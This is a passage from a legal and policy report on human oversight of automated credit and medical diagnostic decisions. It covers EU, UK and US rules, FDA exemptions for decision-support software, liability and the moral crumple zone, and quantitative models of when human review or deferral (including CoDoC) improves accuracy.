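The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as *high-risk*, a category that carries detailed duties. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt. Some diagnostic software is also high-risk through medical device law. The duties for credit systems were due to apply in August 2026, but a separate part of the omnibus package postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Council adopted that part on 29 June 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European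 Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

Article 14 of the Act requires a company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, a term the article itself uses. Lenders that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before lenders first use the system, they must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

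Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan. A lender could comply by having a trained team that monitors the system's results and can intervene, while the software decides most applications. The article also sets no numerical standard, such as how many of a model's errors an overseer should catch. A developer could satisfy the part about automation bias with an on-screen warning and a training course, unless regulators or technical standards demand more.

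The consumer credit directive of 2023 (Directive 2023/2225) is less ambitious but more concrete. National laws based on it were to apply from 20 November 2026, and they generally cover consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask the lender for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing. She can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give her view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her about the automated processing and her right to a human assessment.

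The word "involves" avoids a difficulty with Article 22. The woman whose application goes to an officer with a 7% estimate attached also has these rights, whether the officer spent half an hour on the file or four seconds, so nobody has to investigate the first officer's conduct before she can get a review. However, the directive does not specify who should carry out the review, and an officer who sees the same score and file may well reach the same result.

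### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Article 22 from February 2026. A lender now needs one of the three exceptions only if it uses sensitive data such as health records. Otherwise it can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The lender must tell people about significant automatic decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

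The Act defines an automatic decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts the European regulators' test into the statute. Earlier guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, helps explain the phrase. Under that guidance, a reviewer should weigh and interpret the software's recommendation, look at all the available data, consider additional factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation.

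American federal law has no general equivalent. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender usually has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Stating that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must be factors the model actually scored, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see their relevance.

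The duty to give reasons is the same whether a model or a loan officer refuses the applicant. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed changes to the regulation's rules on discrimination but not to this duty. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to a copy and lets her dispute errors with the credit bureau, which must investigate. If a stranger's default is on her file, she can have it removed this way, but the lender does not have to reconsider, so she may have to apply again.

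| Rule | Applies when | What the applicant can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone takes a decision with significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to state her view and contest the decision |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | The credit assessment involves automated processing | An explanation, a chance to state her view, a review of the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, a way to contest |
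| US Regulation B | A lender refuses credit, by any method | The specific principal reasons |

The American approach avoids the question of whether a person was really involved. It also relies more on the applicant, who has to recognise from a few short reasons that something is wrong. The two approaches can be combined, and the consumer credit directive nearly does so.

### What human review is meant to achieve

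Legislators and judges have given several reasons for involving a person, and these call for different arrangements.

One reason to involve a person is to correct errors. Under the GDPR's preamble, companies should correct inaccurate data and keep the risk of errors small. A reviewer helps with this only if she catches more mistakes than she introduces, which usually requires information the model lacks. Experiments with loan officers, discussed later, measure how often review helps.

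The right to contest a decision lets the applicant point out an error herself. She already knows whether the default on her file is hers, so the reviewer only has to listen, check the evidence and have the power to change the result. This is a more realistic task than watching for rare mistakes in hundreds of files. But people who lack time, confidence or fluency in the language may be the least likely to use this right.

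In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU also referred to the risk of discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin or health. Case-by-case review is poorly suited to preventing it, because officers can discriminate themselves and cannot see patterns across applicants when they read one file at a time. Suppose a model refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% of equally reliable applicants from another. Each file may contain a plausible reason for refusal, so an officer will not notice the difference. A statistician with all the results could find it quickly, provided the lender is allowed to hold data on ethnicity.

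One reason to make an identifiable person answer for a credit decision is accountability. A lender can be legally responsible for its automatic decisions without naming an officer for each one, so the benefit is mostly internal, in that someone has to be able to explain the decision and has a reason to care about it. But if the officer has two minutes per file and is criticized for overriding the system, naming her mainly gives the lender someone to blame.

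The last reason, dignity, does not depend on accuracy. Scoring, as the judgment describes it, assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as its members did. An applicant may object to that even if the forecasts are right on average. Reuben Binns makes a related argument in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that individual justice requires someone to assess each case on its own merits, which can justify human discretion. A sceptic could reply that loan officers also generalise from earlier borrowers, only less openly. A refused applicant may also care more about getting the loan than about who considered her request. But if the aim is dignity, token human approval does not serve it, because nobody has considered her case.

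### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, criticizes human oversight requirements as a whole in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared the assumptions behind 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies require of them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and are poor at telling the two apart.

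Green's second and more damaging claim is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it can make matters worse, because it gives agencies and software vendors a reason to use systems they could not otherwise defend. When a model produces unjust results, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch them. Green therefore argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

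Green's argument concerns governments and applies only partly to lenders. A bank loses money when its model approves people who default, so it has a reason to test the model. A welfare office may lack that reason. But the bank has much less reason to look for good applicants whom the model refuses, since it never sees them repay. Green's worry therefore applies mainly to refusals, which Article 22 was written to control.

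Defenders of human review can answer that Green treats several tasks as one. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people serve many roles in automated systems, from correcting errors to protecting dignity, and that lawmakers should specify the role they want and equip the person for it. Evidence that people are poor at spotting a model's errors is a strong objection to relying on them to correct those errors, but a much weaker objection to having an officer respond to a complaint when there are new documents to consider.

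They can also point out that, under European law, the regulators' test does not count token approval by a person as a safeguard, and that the SCHUFA judgment prevents a credit bureau from avoiding responsibility by leaving the final decision to a bank that follows its scores. But these protections depend on enforcement. The responsible regulator found nothing wrong in OQ's case, and she waited more than five years from her complaint to the ruling, longer than all but a few people refused a car loan would persist.

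The reply is weakest against Green's demand for evidence. A lender can comply with Article 22 by showing that its officers have authority, competence and access to the file. It does not have to show that they decide better than the model would alone, or that they find the applicants the model wrongly refuses. To test whether officers decide better, the lender could have them record their own judgements before they see the score, then compare the judgements and scores with later repayments. To test whether they find wrongly refused applicants, it would have to lend to some of the people the model rejects.

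## What the law requires of diagnostic software, and its reasons

Medical law mostly regulates the product, whereas the credit laws regulate decisions. In the United States, a doctor's ability to check the software's advice can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the software at all. The FDA oversees medical devices, including much of the software intended for diagnosis or treatment. Makers of riskier devices generally have to submit evidence to the agency before they can sell them. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals.

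### The four criteria

The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It is one long sentence in the U.S. Code, which the FDA divides into four criteria. Software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
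3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose sensor counts as a pattern. The third criterion excludes software that advises patients, even if it gives them the same advice a doctor would see.

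The fourth criterion makes it tolerable to exempt software that meets the others. If a doctor can see why the software suggests a drug, she can reject a bad suggestion, and the FDA has less need to test the software first because her review takes the place of its own. But Congress based the criterion on the maker's intent, and nobody has to measure what doctors do. The software could remain exempt even if every doctor in a hospital accepted its suggestions within four seconds and neither they nor the FDA had examined its advice.

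Congress allowed the health secretary to withdraw the exemption. To do so, the secretary must find that using the software would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. The secretary must consider, among other factors, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

The FDA explains how it reads the criteria in guidance, which does not bind makers. It issued the latest edition, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 6 and replaced it on January 29 with a version that corrected a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. To meet the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling give four kinds of information:

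- the purpose of the product and the professionals and patients it is for
- the data it needs, and why they matter
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including whether the test patients resemble the doctor's own
- facts about the individual patient that bear on the advice, including any missing or unexpected data

In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, but the size of the training set doesn't explain why this patient should have an ultrasound. The FDA would regulate the software even though the use isn't urgent and the doctor has time to think. This is because the doctor cannot see which facts from the record the software used, which of them influenced the recommendation most, or whether the developer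 tested it on separate data.

### Three products in one hospital

Suppose a hospital buys three products. The first suggests drugs for high blood pressure by comparing a patient's age, kidney function and allergies with a published guideline, and shows the relevant passage. The second marks suspicious areas on mammograms and rates how likely each is to be cancer. The third searches patients' records for signs of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and alerts the nurse if it finds them.

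| Criterion | Drug suggestion | Mammogram reader | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Meets it | Fails | Meets it with occasional measurements, fails with hourly ones |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Fails | Same as above |
| 3. Recommendation, not directive | Meets it with a list of options | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Basis open to review | Meets it if the guideline, inputs and gaps are visible | Makes no difference | Fails, because there is no time |
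| Result | Exempt | Device | Device |

The mammogram-reading software is regulated because it analyses an image, however good its explanations are. But if a radiologist reads the image and types in the findings, the FDA does not intend to regulate software that turns those findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation, provided that a professional revises and finalises the report. The same sentence in a report can therefore come from regulated or unregulated software, depending on whether the software or a radiologist analysed the image.

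The sepsis alarm fails for a different reason. The FDA assumes that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, so her presence protects the patient less.

### What changed in January 2026

In the 2022 edition of *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA had read the exemption more narrowly. It held that software giving a single specific answer failed the third criterion, reasoning that a doctor who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without looking further than a doctor who sees several. As the law firm Covington points out, developers therefore seemed to need a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate.

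| Issue | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4, though the FDA's examples still cite both |
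| Automation bias | Mainly a reason to exclude single answers | A reason to require a reviewable basis |
| Account of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user |

Under its new policy on software that gives a single recommendation, the FDA promises not to enforce the law but has not declared such software exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that this lets the agency change its mind. The FDA also does not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have to guess what it means. Two competent doctors often choose different drugs for the same patient, and software that shows only one drug may hide a real choice.

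Lawyers, by contrast, object that the FDA is too concerned about automation bias. In 2022, Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* argued that part of the agency's reading was narrower than Congress intended. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA still supports its concern with a single 2004 paper, published by an aeronautics institute, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the FDA also cited no evidence that doctors had become better at questioning single answers when it removed its warning about them. Later sections describe experiments that test whether doctors question such answers.

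The guidance changed little for mammogram readers or sepsis alarms, but it changed the rules for risk scores considerably. Covington sees no fundamental shift. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) describes the guidance as relaxing key device requirements and calls for more safety research to accompany it. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome parts of the guidance but warn that risk scores may endanger patients without proper validation. The FDA issued the changes without first inviting public comment.

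### The incentive to call it advice

Whether the FDA regulates software that predicts heart disease can depend on how the prediction is presented. The agency will tolerate software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA intends to regulate. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance does not specify where the boundary lies between these two cases.

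The company with the sepsis alarm could try to avoid the cost of FDA review by switching off the alarm and showing "possible sepsis" in a list of diagnoses that the doctor reads on her morning round. The FDA's examples include a similar list that draws on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The model and its errors would be the same, but if a patient deteriorated at midnight, nobody would see the warning until morning. An agency that considered how doctors actually use the software might still object, because sepsis is urgent however the warning is displayed.

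In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which addresses another FDA proposal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that if a small difference in how a product is described brings much heavier duties, makers may design products to avoid those duties rather than to reduce risk. The Chamber represents the companies that would bear the duties, but critics who want stricter rules could use the same argument.

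There is still a good case for the exemption. Doctors already use textbooks, guidelines and dose calculators that the FDA does not approve, and software that looks up the same information is not obviously more dangerous. Regulatory review costs money and delays updates, which matters when guidelines change. The fourth criterion also gives makers a commercial reason to reveal their sources, test data and missing inputs. If they had to seek clearance regardless, they might disclose less.

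The case against relying on disclosure is that a company can disclose information much more easily than a doctor can review it. A doctor with 12 minutes per patient may never open the validation summary, and may not be able to judge it if she does. Because she sees patients one at a time, she could also use the software for months without noticing that it recommends the wrong dose for one patient in 200. A test on several thousand records could reveal the problem before the product went on sale. A readable explanation is therefore a poor substitute for evidence of accuracy, even with a conscientious doctor. This matters less for a guideline-based suggestion, because she can compare it with the guideline.

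Generative AI makes the fourth criterion harder to apply. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that large language models fail it because the real basis for their output is a calculation no doctor can inspect, their explanations are just more output, and their citations may be invented or may not support the claim. The first objection seems too strict, because the FDA asks for enough information to judge the recommendation, and a doctor can check a dose against the drug's label without knowing how the model arrived at it. The objection about citations is more serious, because a real article with a plausible title can seem to support a claim when it doesn't, and a doctor would have to read the article to find out.

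The FDA has not settled which AI software counts as a medical device. Its January guidance never discusses AI specifically, according to Covington. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA left the question open. The discussion paper sorts software by the consequences of an error and by how independently the software acts. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) lists the four levels of independence: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. They resemble Liu and Liu's scale but apply only to products that count as devices. The FDA plans to draft formal guidance over the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical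 robots next year* (2026).

### Europe regulates the advice too

The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health or require surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upward, a notified body (an organisation that a government has designated to assess devices) must be involved before the product goes on sale.

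EU and US law can treat the drug suggestion differently. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU considered French software that used patients' data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, and held that such software can be a medical device. The FDA lists alerts about drug interactions and allergies among its examples of exempt software. A company could therefore sell the same program freely in the US but need certification from a notified body in the EU. Rule 11's wording would probably put the mammogram reader and the sepsis alarm in the higher classes, since either can contribute to a death.

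European makers still benefit from describing their products modestly, because the intended purpose affects the class. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the line between informing a decision and driving it depends on the purpose the maker states, while the software's real influence depends on how clinicians behave. In Europe the maker's description affects which class applies, whereas in the United States it may affect whether the software is reviewed at all.

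AI devices that a notified body must assess are also high-risk under the AI Act, so their makers will have to design them for human oversight. The package that postponed the duties for credit systems set a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising device law, including Rule 11, so the device classes may have changed by then.

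### Who answers for a diagnosis

Lawmakers also involve doctors because somebody has to answer for the result. American states let only licensed people practise medicine, and a licensing board can suspend a doctor who signs reports without reading them, whereas a software company has no medical licence to suspend. These laws determine who signs, but do little to ensure a careful review. For example, since 2025, California has required clinics that send patients AI-written messages about clinical matters to add a disclaimer, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, however briefly.

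Malpractice liability depends more on what the doctor did. A patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused the injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen argue in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the law therefore favours doctors who follow standard practice, even when unusual advice from software would have been better. The legally safest way to use such software is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. A hospital that bought it to improve on standard practice would gain little from using it this way.

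Suing the software's maker is often harder. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, which affects whether the stricter rules on defective products apply. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Having a doctor between the software and the patient then protects the company as well as the patient.

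### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator often had only limited control over what happened.

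One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, now flying by hand with confusing instruments, stalled the aircraft. Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying manually and then returned control to them without reliable speed readings. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes instead.

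A radiologist who has to approve 100 drafts a day could end up in a similar position. The hospital chose the software and the workload, and the maker chose the cut-off, but the radiologist signs the report. Elish argues that responsibility should depend on control and that a signature is weak evidence of control, but does not claim that operators are always blameless.

Those who defend holding doctors responsible can reply that a doctor has more freedom than a pilot in a stall, because she can examine the patient, order another scan or ask a colleague. If she ignores an obvious tumour, blaming her seems fair. This argument is convincing for a careful consultation but much less so for the 100 drafts. Defenders can add that insurers or hospitals usually pay the damages, but a payment in a doctor's name goes into a federal database that American hospitals consult when they hire, so it can still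 hurt her job prospects.

Legislators can also move liability towards the maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does so for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not prove that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect that the patient has shown to be likely.

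The directive addresses Elish's concern most directly where both the software and the doctor were at fault. The doctor's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, although the maker may seek a contribution from her or the hospital under national law. But a missed cancer does not prove a defect, because software with a sensitivity of 90% will miss one cancer in ten even when it works as described. A maker could also point to instructions that a radiologist must check every image, since courts consider a product's presentation when deciding how safe people may expect it to be.

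When researchers let people choose among several parties, many blamed the doctor. Khullar and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American adults and 192 physicians for *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Among the public, 66% thought the physician should be liable for an error in care involving AI, and 33% thought the vendor should be. Among physicians, the figures were 57% and 44%. This fits Elish's account but does not show that the public is wrong, because the survey asked about errors in general, not how much control the doctor had.

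### What mock jurors decide

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which software advised a physician on treatment. The software recommended standard or unusual care, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every story, the patient was harmed. Participants then judged whether the physician had acted reasonably.

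Participants judged physicians more favorably when they accepted the software's advice to give standard care. Physicians who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard treatment instead, did not benefit in the same way. Participants therefore seemed to give some weight to the software's recommendation as well as to standard practice, whereas Price and colleagues' analysis would suggest that only standard practice mattered. This weakens one legal reason for doctors to ignore the software's advice.

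In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had participants read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682). The researchers varied only what the AI had found and what participants learned about its error rates. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

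| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed an abnormality was blamed more if an AI had found it than if no AI had been used. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist gained little protection, and the small differences from the first row could be chance. Information about error rates reduced the blame considerably in the brain bleed case, but its effects in the cancer case were smaller and could also be chance.

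The risk of being sued could distort the review that the law relies on. A careful radiologist in the earlier screening example rightly dismisses most flags. But if one of those flags turns out to be cancer and the patient sues, jurors who don't know about the other flags may see a doctor who ignored a correct warning. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to recall more healthy women. She would still review every flag, but she would filter out fewer false ones.

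These results show how lay people react to short scenarios, which is quite different from how courts decide claims. Participants heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate, and most real malpractice claims end before a verdict. Both experiments also asked only about the doctor, so they cannot show whether jurors would shift blame to a software maker or hospital that was also being sued.

In a later experiment, Bernstein and colleagues varied whether the radiologist read the scan alone before seeing the AI's result. In both cases, the AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. About three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available. Just over half did when she had read it alone first and then again with the result. A hospital may therefore give radiologists some legal protection by hiding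 the software's marks until they have recorded an opinion, but they would have to read every scan twice.

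## When a human check should reduce errors: the theory

Many of the rules described above assume that a competent person who examines a case will improve the decision. Simple arithmetic shows when she will. Suppose a model gives the wrong output in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs and spoils a share *s* of the right ones by changing them. The final error rate is

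*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

The first term counts the model's errors that she misses, and the second counts the errors she adds. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*.

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but changes 3% of its right outputs to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 20 of the 50 wrong outputs but spoils 28 or 29 of the 950 right ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. Because there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, she can spoil at most 2.1% of the right outputs without adding errors overall. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time and she still corrects 40% of its errors, the limit drops to 0.4%. A reviewer who improved on the old model's decisions can therefore make the new model's decisions worse without becoming less skilled.

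A manager can't calculate *c* and *s* without knowing the right answers, and nobody learns whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Both rates also depend on working conditions, such as whether the reviewer has two minutes or thirty. Later sections report experiments that measured both rates.

### Errors that cost different amounts

Counting errors gives a default and a wrongly refused applicant equal weight. In the car loan example, a default costs the lender 5,400 dollars, while refusing someone who would have repaid costs it 600. Suppose an officer with the same correction and spoiling rates reviews 1,000 approvals, of which 50 would default. She prevents 20 defaults, saving 108,000 dollars, and turns away 28 or 29 good borrowers, losing about 17,000. Her 500 hours cost 30,000. The lender gains about 61,000 dollars even though it makes more wrong decisions. This figure leaves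 out the harm to the good borrowers she turned away.

Review can also reduce the number of errors but lose money. Among 200 refused applicants with an average default risk of 25%, about 150 would have repaid. If an officer approves 40 of them at random, about 30 repay and 10 default. The lender makes 20 fewer wrong decisions, but it gains $18,000 from the loans that are repaid and loses $54,000 on the defaults.

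Suppose the AI is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but changes a fraction *s* of its correct decisions to wrong ones. Let *A* be the cost of an error she corrects, *B* the cost of one she introduces, and *t* the cost of her time per case. Review is worthwhile if *ecA* is greater than (1 − *e*)*sB* + *t*.

In the screening example, much depends on these costs. Of 10,000 women, the software flagged 551, including 497 who were healthy, and cleared 9,449, including 6 who had cancer. The table applies the 40% and 3% rates to both groups.

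| Software's output | Wrong outputs | Reviewer corrects | Reviewer spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 flags | 497 | 199 needless recalls avoided | 1.6 cancers dismissed |
| 9,449 all-clears | 6 | 2.4 cancers found | 283 needless recalls added |

When radiologists review the women the AI flagged, they spare about 123 healthy women a recall for each cancer they wrongly dismiss. When they review the women it cleared, they recall about 118 healthy women for each cancer they find. Leaving aside the radiologists' time, a programme that considers a missed cancer as bad as 50 needless recalls should have them review only the flagged women. If it considers a missed cancer as bad as 200 needless recalls, it should recall every flagged woman and have them review only the cleared women. Real radiologists' error rates would presumably differ between the two groups, so a hospital would have to measure them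 separately.

### Why independent information matters

To correct many errors while spoiling few right outputs, a reviewer usually needs information the model lacks.

Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of having a disease, and the software gives a warning. Such warnings are 10 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, so the warning has a *likelihood ratio* of 10. It raises the odds of disease from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. A clinician then examines the patient and finds a sign with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the sign is independent of the warning, both among patients with the disease and among those without it, the odds rise to 50:99, or about 34%. But if the sign is just the shadow in the image that triggered the warning, it adds no information and the probability stays at about 9%.

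A clinician who mistakes the repeated evidence for new evidence will estimate a probability of 34% when the correct figure is 9%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study this mistake, called *correlation neglect*, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They split the effect of advice into the value of its new information and the harm from using it badly. If the harm is larger than the value, even informative advice makes the person's decisions worse.

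What happens as the software improves depends on how much of its evidence the person already has:

- With little overlap, advice helps even a person who double-counts, until the software becomes good enough to do better alone.
- With moderate overlap, weak software makes her worse, stronger software helps her, and very strong software does better without her.
- With high overlap, advice never produces the best decisions. She should decide alone until the software overtakes her, and then it should decide alone.

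In all three cases, software alone therefore eventually makes better decisions than a person advised by it, but only if people never learn to use the advice better. Amin and colleagues also assume that the person knows exactly how accurate the software is and misjudges only the overlap, so their model excludes algorithm aversion.

Lenders have a reason to let officers phone applicants, since an officer who only rereads the credit record mostly sees information the model has already used. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying errors. Even when a person and a model are both accurate, combining their forecasts is more accurate than either alone only if their errors are correlated in the right way. Current models did not meet this condition by default on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and prompts intended to make their errors differ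 from people's had little effect.

### Which cases to refer

A lender or hospital can limit human review to the cases where it is likely to help. It would refer a case when the expected loss from the reviewer's decision, plus the cost of her time, is lower than the expected loss from the model's decision.

For the car loan, the expected loss from approving an applicant with default probability *p* is 5,400*p* dollars, and the expected loss from refusing is 600(1 − *p*) dollars. At the 10% cut-off, both are 540 dollars. Suppose a half-hour review by an officer costs 30 dollars and removes a tenth of the expected loss. At the cut-off, the review saves 54 dollars, so the lender should refer the case. At 2%, the expected loss from approving is only 108 dollars, and the review would save about 11 dollars, which is less than it costs.

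On these numbers, the lender should refer every applicant with a default risk between about 5.6% and 50%, a much wider range than the 5% to 15% in the earlier example. The upper limit is high because even an applicant with a 30% default risk has a 70% chance of repaying. It is probably too high, since an officer needs much stronger evidence to change the decision at 40% than at 11%. Still, a range that looks symmetrical around the cut-off can leave out many of the refusals most worth checking.

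Sending people the cases where the model is least certain ignores how accurate people are on those cases, and they may be no better than the model. *Learning to defer* trains a model to take the person's accuracy into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that if all errors are equally bad and review is free, the best policy refers a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Under this policy, a case should go to a radiologist who is right 95% of the time on similar images even if the model is 90% sure. If the model is only 60% sure but the radiologist would be right only half the time, the model should decide.

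Training a model to refer cases to an expert requires past cases with the model's input data, the right answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add a "refer" output to an ordinary classifier. Training rewards this output on cases the expert got right. An adjustable weight can reduce the importance of classifying those cases correctly, so that training focuses on the others.

A test of the method used a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, but the experts were simulated. One was always right when the image showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. The combined system outperformed both the expert and the model, so the method can learn where an expert is strong if the pattern is simple. Real radiologists' strengths may be much harder to learn.

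Researchers have since extended the method to several experts, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews and develops this work. A lender could use the extended method to send applications from self-employed people to one officer and suspected fraud cases to another. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) combines referral with advice for the expert who receives the case.

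### CoDoC

Hospitals often cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy, so Google researchers designed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to work without changing it. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, use these to estimate whether the software or the clinician does better at each score. The estimate includes a chosen weight for sensitivity relative to specificity, and is smoothed across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cases don't determine the rule. CoDoC typically accepts the software's result when the score is very low or very high and refers cases with scores in between to the clinician.

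The table shows results for 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months of their mammogram. The CoDoC results are for the settings that favour specificity.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| One radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two radiologists, with a further opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
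| CoDoC, referring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, referring to the two-radiologist process | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

Referring only some women to the two-radiologist process gave slightly better results than sending everyone through it, and needed only a third of the readings. This fits the break-even test, since radiologists cannot introduce errors into easy cases they never see. But it makes the decision automatic for most women, so a hospital using CoDoC this way would need permission for more than an advisory system.

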